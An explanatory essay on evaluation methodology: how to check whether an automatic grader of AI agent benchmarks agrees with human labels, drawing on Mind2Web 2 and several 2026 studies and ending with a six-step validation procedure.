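When an automatic grader and a person disagree, sometimes the person is factually wrong. *Mind2Web 2* (2025) is a benchmark of 130 tasks in which agents search the live web and write long answers with citations. Its grader divides each answer into small yes-or-no checks, such as whether a cited page supports a stated price. To test the grader, a person who knew the tasks well but had not helped build the grader made 720 of these checks by hand, on 30 answers.

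The person and the grader differed on 35 checks. A developer of the grader reviewed all 35 with the person, and they concluded that 27 were human mistakes. In three of the other eight, the grader was too strict or too lenient. In four, it could not see text hidden in collapsed sections of a web page, and in the last, the answer's two sources gave different years.

Mistakes like these are unsurprising in tedious work. One of the people who attempted the benchmark's search tasks listed the University of Waterloo, in Canada, as an American institution. The 27 mistakes amount to 3.8% of the checks, so even a flawless automatic grader would have agreed with the person who made them only about 96% of the time. Human labels with that many errors would make it hard to tell a very good grader from a good one.

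Independent slips make a grader look worse than it is, while mistakes that the person and the grader share make it look better.

### Re-checking only the disagreements

Rechecking only the disagreements to correct human slips can raise agreement but not lower it when labels are yes-or-no, because the person either keeps the label or changes it to the grader's. Suppose a person and a grader differ on 20 of 100 runs, and the person relabels those 20 by tossing a coin. About ten labels change, and agreement rises from 80% to about 90%, even though a coin toss gives no information about which label is right. If the person relabelled all 100 runs that way, agreement would fall to about 50%.

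Wang and Sang (2026) noticed this problem in their own work, *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring*, which studies cases where the software running a model fails to recognise its attempts to use a tool. They counted these attempts with a program that searches for a text pattern, not with a language model. One annotator labelled 98 outputs without seeing the program's verdicts and agreed with the program on 86.7% of them, with a kappa of 0.713.

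The annotator and the program disagreed on 13 outputs. In 11 of these, the annotator mistook a block of code for a direct answer and stopped reading before the tool call. In another, the annotation file had cut off the output before the call. Wang and Sang showed the annotator the relevant passages again, and the annotator changed 10 of the 13 labels. Agreement rose to 96.9% and kappa to 0.936.

Wang and Sang do not accept 0.936 as evidence of reliability, although many of the mistakes were real. They had re-examined only the outputs on which the annotator disagreed with the program, and all ten label changes matched the program's verdicts. They brought in a second annotator, who saw the outputs in full and in a different order, without the program's verdicts or the first annotator's labels. A third person then judged the 15 outputs on which the two annotators and the program did not all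 agree, and disagreed with the program on six.

| Labels used | Share of the program's 40 clear detections confirmed |
|---|---|
| First annotator, blind | 70% |
| First annotator, after re-checking the disagreements | 95% |
| Second annotator, blind | 97.5% |
| Final labels, after the third person's decisions | 90% |

The program's kappa with the final labels was 0.871. The selective re-check corrected real errors but overstated the program's accuracy. One annotator's blind labels were not enough either, because the second annotator's labels favoured the program even more than the re-check did.

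The truncated text probably caused much of the disagreement between the two annotators. They agreed on 61 of the 62 outputs that both saw in identical form, but their kappa over all 97 outputs that both labeled was only 0.736. The longer outputs may also have been harder to judge, but showing both annotators the full text would have easily removed one source of error.

The re-check in *Mind2Web 2* has the same weakness. A developer of the grader led it, and it covered only the 35 disagreements, so any label that changed had to change in the grader's favour. It raised the grader's measured accuracy from 95.1% to the published 99.0%. The 27 human mistakes it found are still believable, because the questions were more factual than most, people could often settle them by opening a web page, and the developer also conceded seven errors by the grader.

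The other 685 checks are much less certain to be free of errors. If the person and the grader were both wrong on 2% of them, the grader would have made about 14 more errors, and its accuracy would be 97%. In their audit, Pham-Dinh and colleagues found errors even in verdicts on which two automatic graders agreed.

An evaluator can look for shared errors by also re-checking a random sample of the matches. If n re-checked matches contain no errors, the error rate among all matches is probably below 3/n. Showing that fewer than 1% of the matches are wrong would therefore take about 300 re-checks with no errors.

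### Labels made after seeing the verdict

A reviewer who can see the grader's verdict may also change a label that was right. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested for this with a second labeller in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*. Their benchmark measures how false claims spread between agents that share a memory. A language model grader decides whether a sentence asserts the false claim, the true one or neither. One of the researchers labelled 120 sentences blind and differed from the grader on 16. The researcher then reviewed those 16 with both labels visible and changed nine, eight of them to the grader's label.

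The team repeated the procedure on 120 short answers, which a fixed rule had sorted by whether they gave the false value, the true value, both, neither or no answer. A second person labelled both samples blind.

| Labels compared | Sentences | Short answers |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher before review and grader | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Researcher after review and grader | 93.3% | 84.2% |
| Second person and grader | 87.5% | 80.8% |
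| Researcher before review and second person | 95.8% | 80.0% |
| Researcher after review and second person | 93.3% | 95.8% |

After the review, the researcher's labels for the sentences agreed more with the grader and less with the second person. Agreement with the second person fell by only three sentences, so this is weak evidence that the verdicts swayed the researcher. But it gives no reason to prefer the reviewed labels, and Li and colleagues treat the blind labels as the real test.

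On the short answers, the review corrected a misunderstanding. In 24 cases the whole answer was the word "unknown", and the researcher had labelled it based on the contents of the shared memory instead of the answer itself. After the review, the researcher agreed with the second person far more often. Both this review and the doubtful one raised agreement with the grader, so the second set of blind labels was needed to tell which review was useful.

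In *RITE*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) recorded people's opinions before and after showing them the grader's verdict. Their benchmark tests how e-commerce agents handle a plausible but wrong value from a tool, and a language model judges whether the agent's final answer still solves the task. Six participants labelled 100 runs, with three people on each run. After they submitted their labels, the software locked the labels and revealed the grader's verdict and reasoning. The participants could then agree, disagree or say they were unsure.

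The majority blind label matched the grader's label on 76 of the 100 runs (kappa 0.318). After the reveal, participants agreed with the grader in 252 of 300 responses (84%). These figures are not directly comparable, because the first counts majority votes on runs and the second counts individual responses.

Based on the published figures for how often the three participants split, their individual blind labels must have matched the grader in 208 to 244 of the 300 cases (69% to 81%). Individual agreement therefore rose by 3 to 15 percentage points after the reveal. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the grader's reasoning may have influenced participants, and they use the blind comparison as their main result.

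The change may have been partly justified. The human majority passed 89 runs, while the grader passed 69. The grader required evidence for every claim that mattered to the task. The participants were asked whether the answer solved the task, and they sometimes accepted answers that were only broadly responsive. They also had little time. The recruitment notice described a job of about 50 minutes, and each participant had 50 runs to label and then review, which leaves about a minute for each run, including its full record.

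All three participants agreed on 80 of the 100 runs, but people who are all in a hurry can easily make the same mistake. A fairer test would give people the grader's criterion and enough time to apply it. Disagreements between people and the grader would then be less likely to come from different instructions, which would make them better evidence about the grader's judgement.

### Reused and incomplete samples

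Labels lose their value as a test of a grader once a team has used them to improve it. In *When Should LLM Agents Forget?*, Vinayaka (2026) graded short answers with a program that compared them with the right answer. An early version searched for the right answer anywhere in the response. A later version still passed responses that began with "UNKNOWN" and then mentioned the right answer. An audit of 80 responses exposed the remaining faults, and Vinayaka rewrote the rules to fix them.

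A high score on those 80 responses would have proved little, because the new rules were written to handle them. Vinayaka therefore froze the program and drew 120 new responses, hiding the verdict, the model and the experimental condition from the annotator. The program and the annotator agreed on 118 of them (98.3%, interval 94.1% to 99.5%). Vinayaka left the two errors unfixed, so the figure still describes the program that produced the published results. A language model grader should likewise be tested on new responses if a team has used labelled examples to revise its prompt.

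Leaving out unclear cases can also make a grader look better, because cases that confuse a person may well confuse the grader too. An agent's published score usually still includes those cases. Ye and Lin's 89% agreement, for example, covers only the 27 logs that their annotator was willing to label. Agreement on all 30 could be from 80% to 90%, depending on the three missing labels. Im's repeat analysis used only the labels both annotators had agreed on, so it is better for comparing evaluators than for estimating each one's accuracy.

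The human check in *Mind2Web 2* excluded answers that had failed completely, because they seemed uninformative. This probably made the check harder for the grader, but it also means the check shows little about how the grader handles empty replies and refusals. An evaluator would need to know that before using labels such as "stalled" and "abstained".

Rare labels also leave wide margins of error here. In Li and colleagues' check, the grader labeled 24 of the 120 sentences as asserting the false claim, and 23 of those matched the researcher's reviewed labels. That is a precision of 96%, with an interval from 80% to 99%. In Vinayaka's second audit, the annotator marked only 40 responses as failures, and the program caught 38 of them. Its specificity, the share of failures it caught, could plausibly be as low as 83%, although its overall agreement is much more certain.

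Repeated answers make a sample less informative than its size suggests. The reply "unknown" appeared 24 times in Li and colleagues' sample, making up a fifth of the short answers. One misunderstanding about that word lowered the researcher's agreement with the rule from 79% on the other answers to 63% overall. Repetition can also inflate a grader's agreement score, because each correct label for the same stock phrase counts as another match. Reports should therefore state how many different texts a sample contains.

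Labels taken from the same run or answer cause a milder form of this problem. The 720 checks in *Mind2Web 2* came from only 30 answers, or 24 checks per answer on average, and one misread page can affect several of them. A standard formula gives the number of independent checks that would be equally informative:

effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of checks, m is the number per answer, and ρ measures how strongly errors within an answer are correlated, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). If ρ were 0.1, the 720 checks would be equivalent to about 218 independent ones, and the margin of error on the original 95.1% agreement would grow from 1.6 to 2.9 points. Im allows for the same problem by calculating intervals from random samples of whole tasks rather than single runs.

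### A procedure for checking a grader

The remedies in these studies can be combined into one procedure:

1. **Fix the labels and the grader.** Write down what each label means, how to treat hard cases and which labels the published score will merge. Try the rules on a few practice runs, then discard those runs.
2. **Draw a fresh sample.** Choose runs at random from those the grader will score, and leave out any that helped to develop it. If rare labels need extra runs, record how many were added so that the results can be reweighted. Count repeated answers.
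3. **Label blind.** Have two people label every run separately, with the grader's criterion and at least the grader's evidence. Hide the verdicts and the agents' names, and let people mark a run as unclear.
4. **Keep the first labels.** Calculate agreement between the two people, and between each person and the grader, before anyone discusses a case.
5. **Settle disagreements without the verdicts.** Give a third person every run on which the two people and the grader were not unanimous, mixed with a random sample of unanimous ones.
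6. **Report the full table.** Publish the counts for every pair of labels, before and after step 5, with the unclear runs and the margins of error.

A made-up example shows why step 5 includes unanimous runs. Suppose both people and the grader all agree on 160 of 200 runs. The third person checks the other 40 runs and 40 of the unanimous ones, and finds that the grader was wrong on 14 of the disputed runs and one of the unanimous runs. The estimated number of errors is 14 + 160 × 1/40 = 18, so the grader is about 91% accurate. If the team had assumed that every unanimous label was right, it would have reported 93%. One error in 40 gives only a rough estimate of the error rate among unanimous runs, and re-checking more of them would make it more precise.
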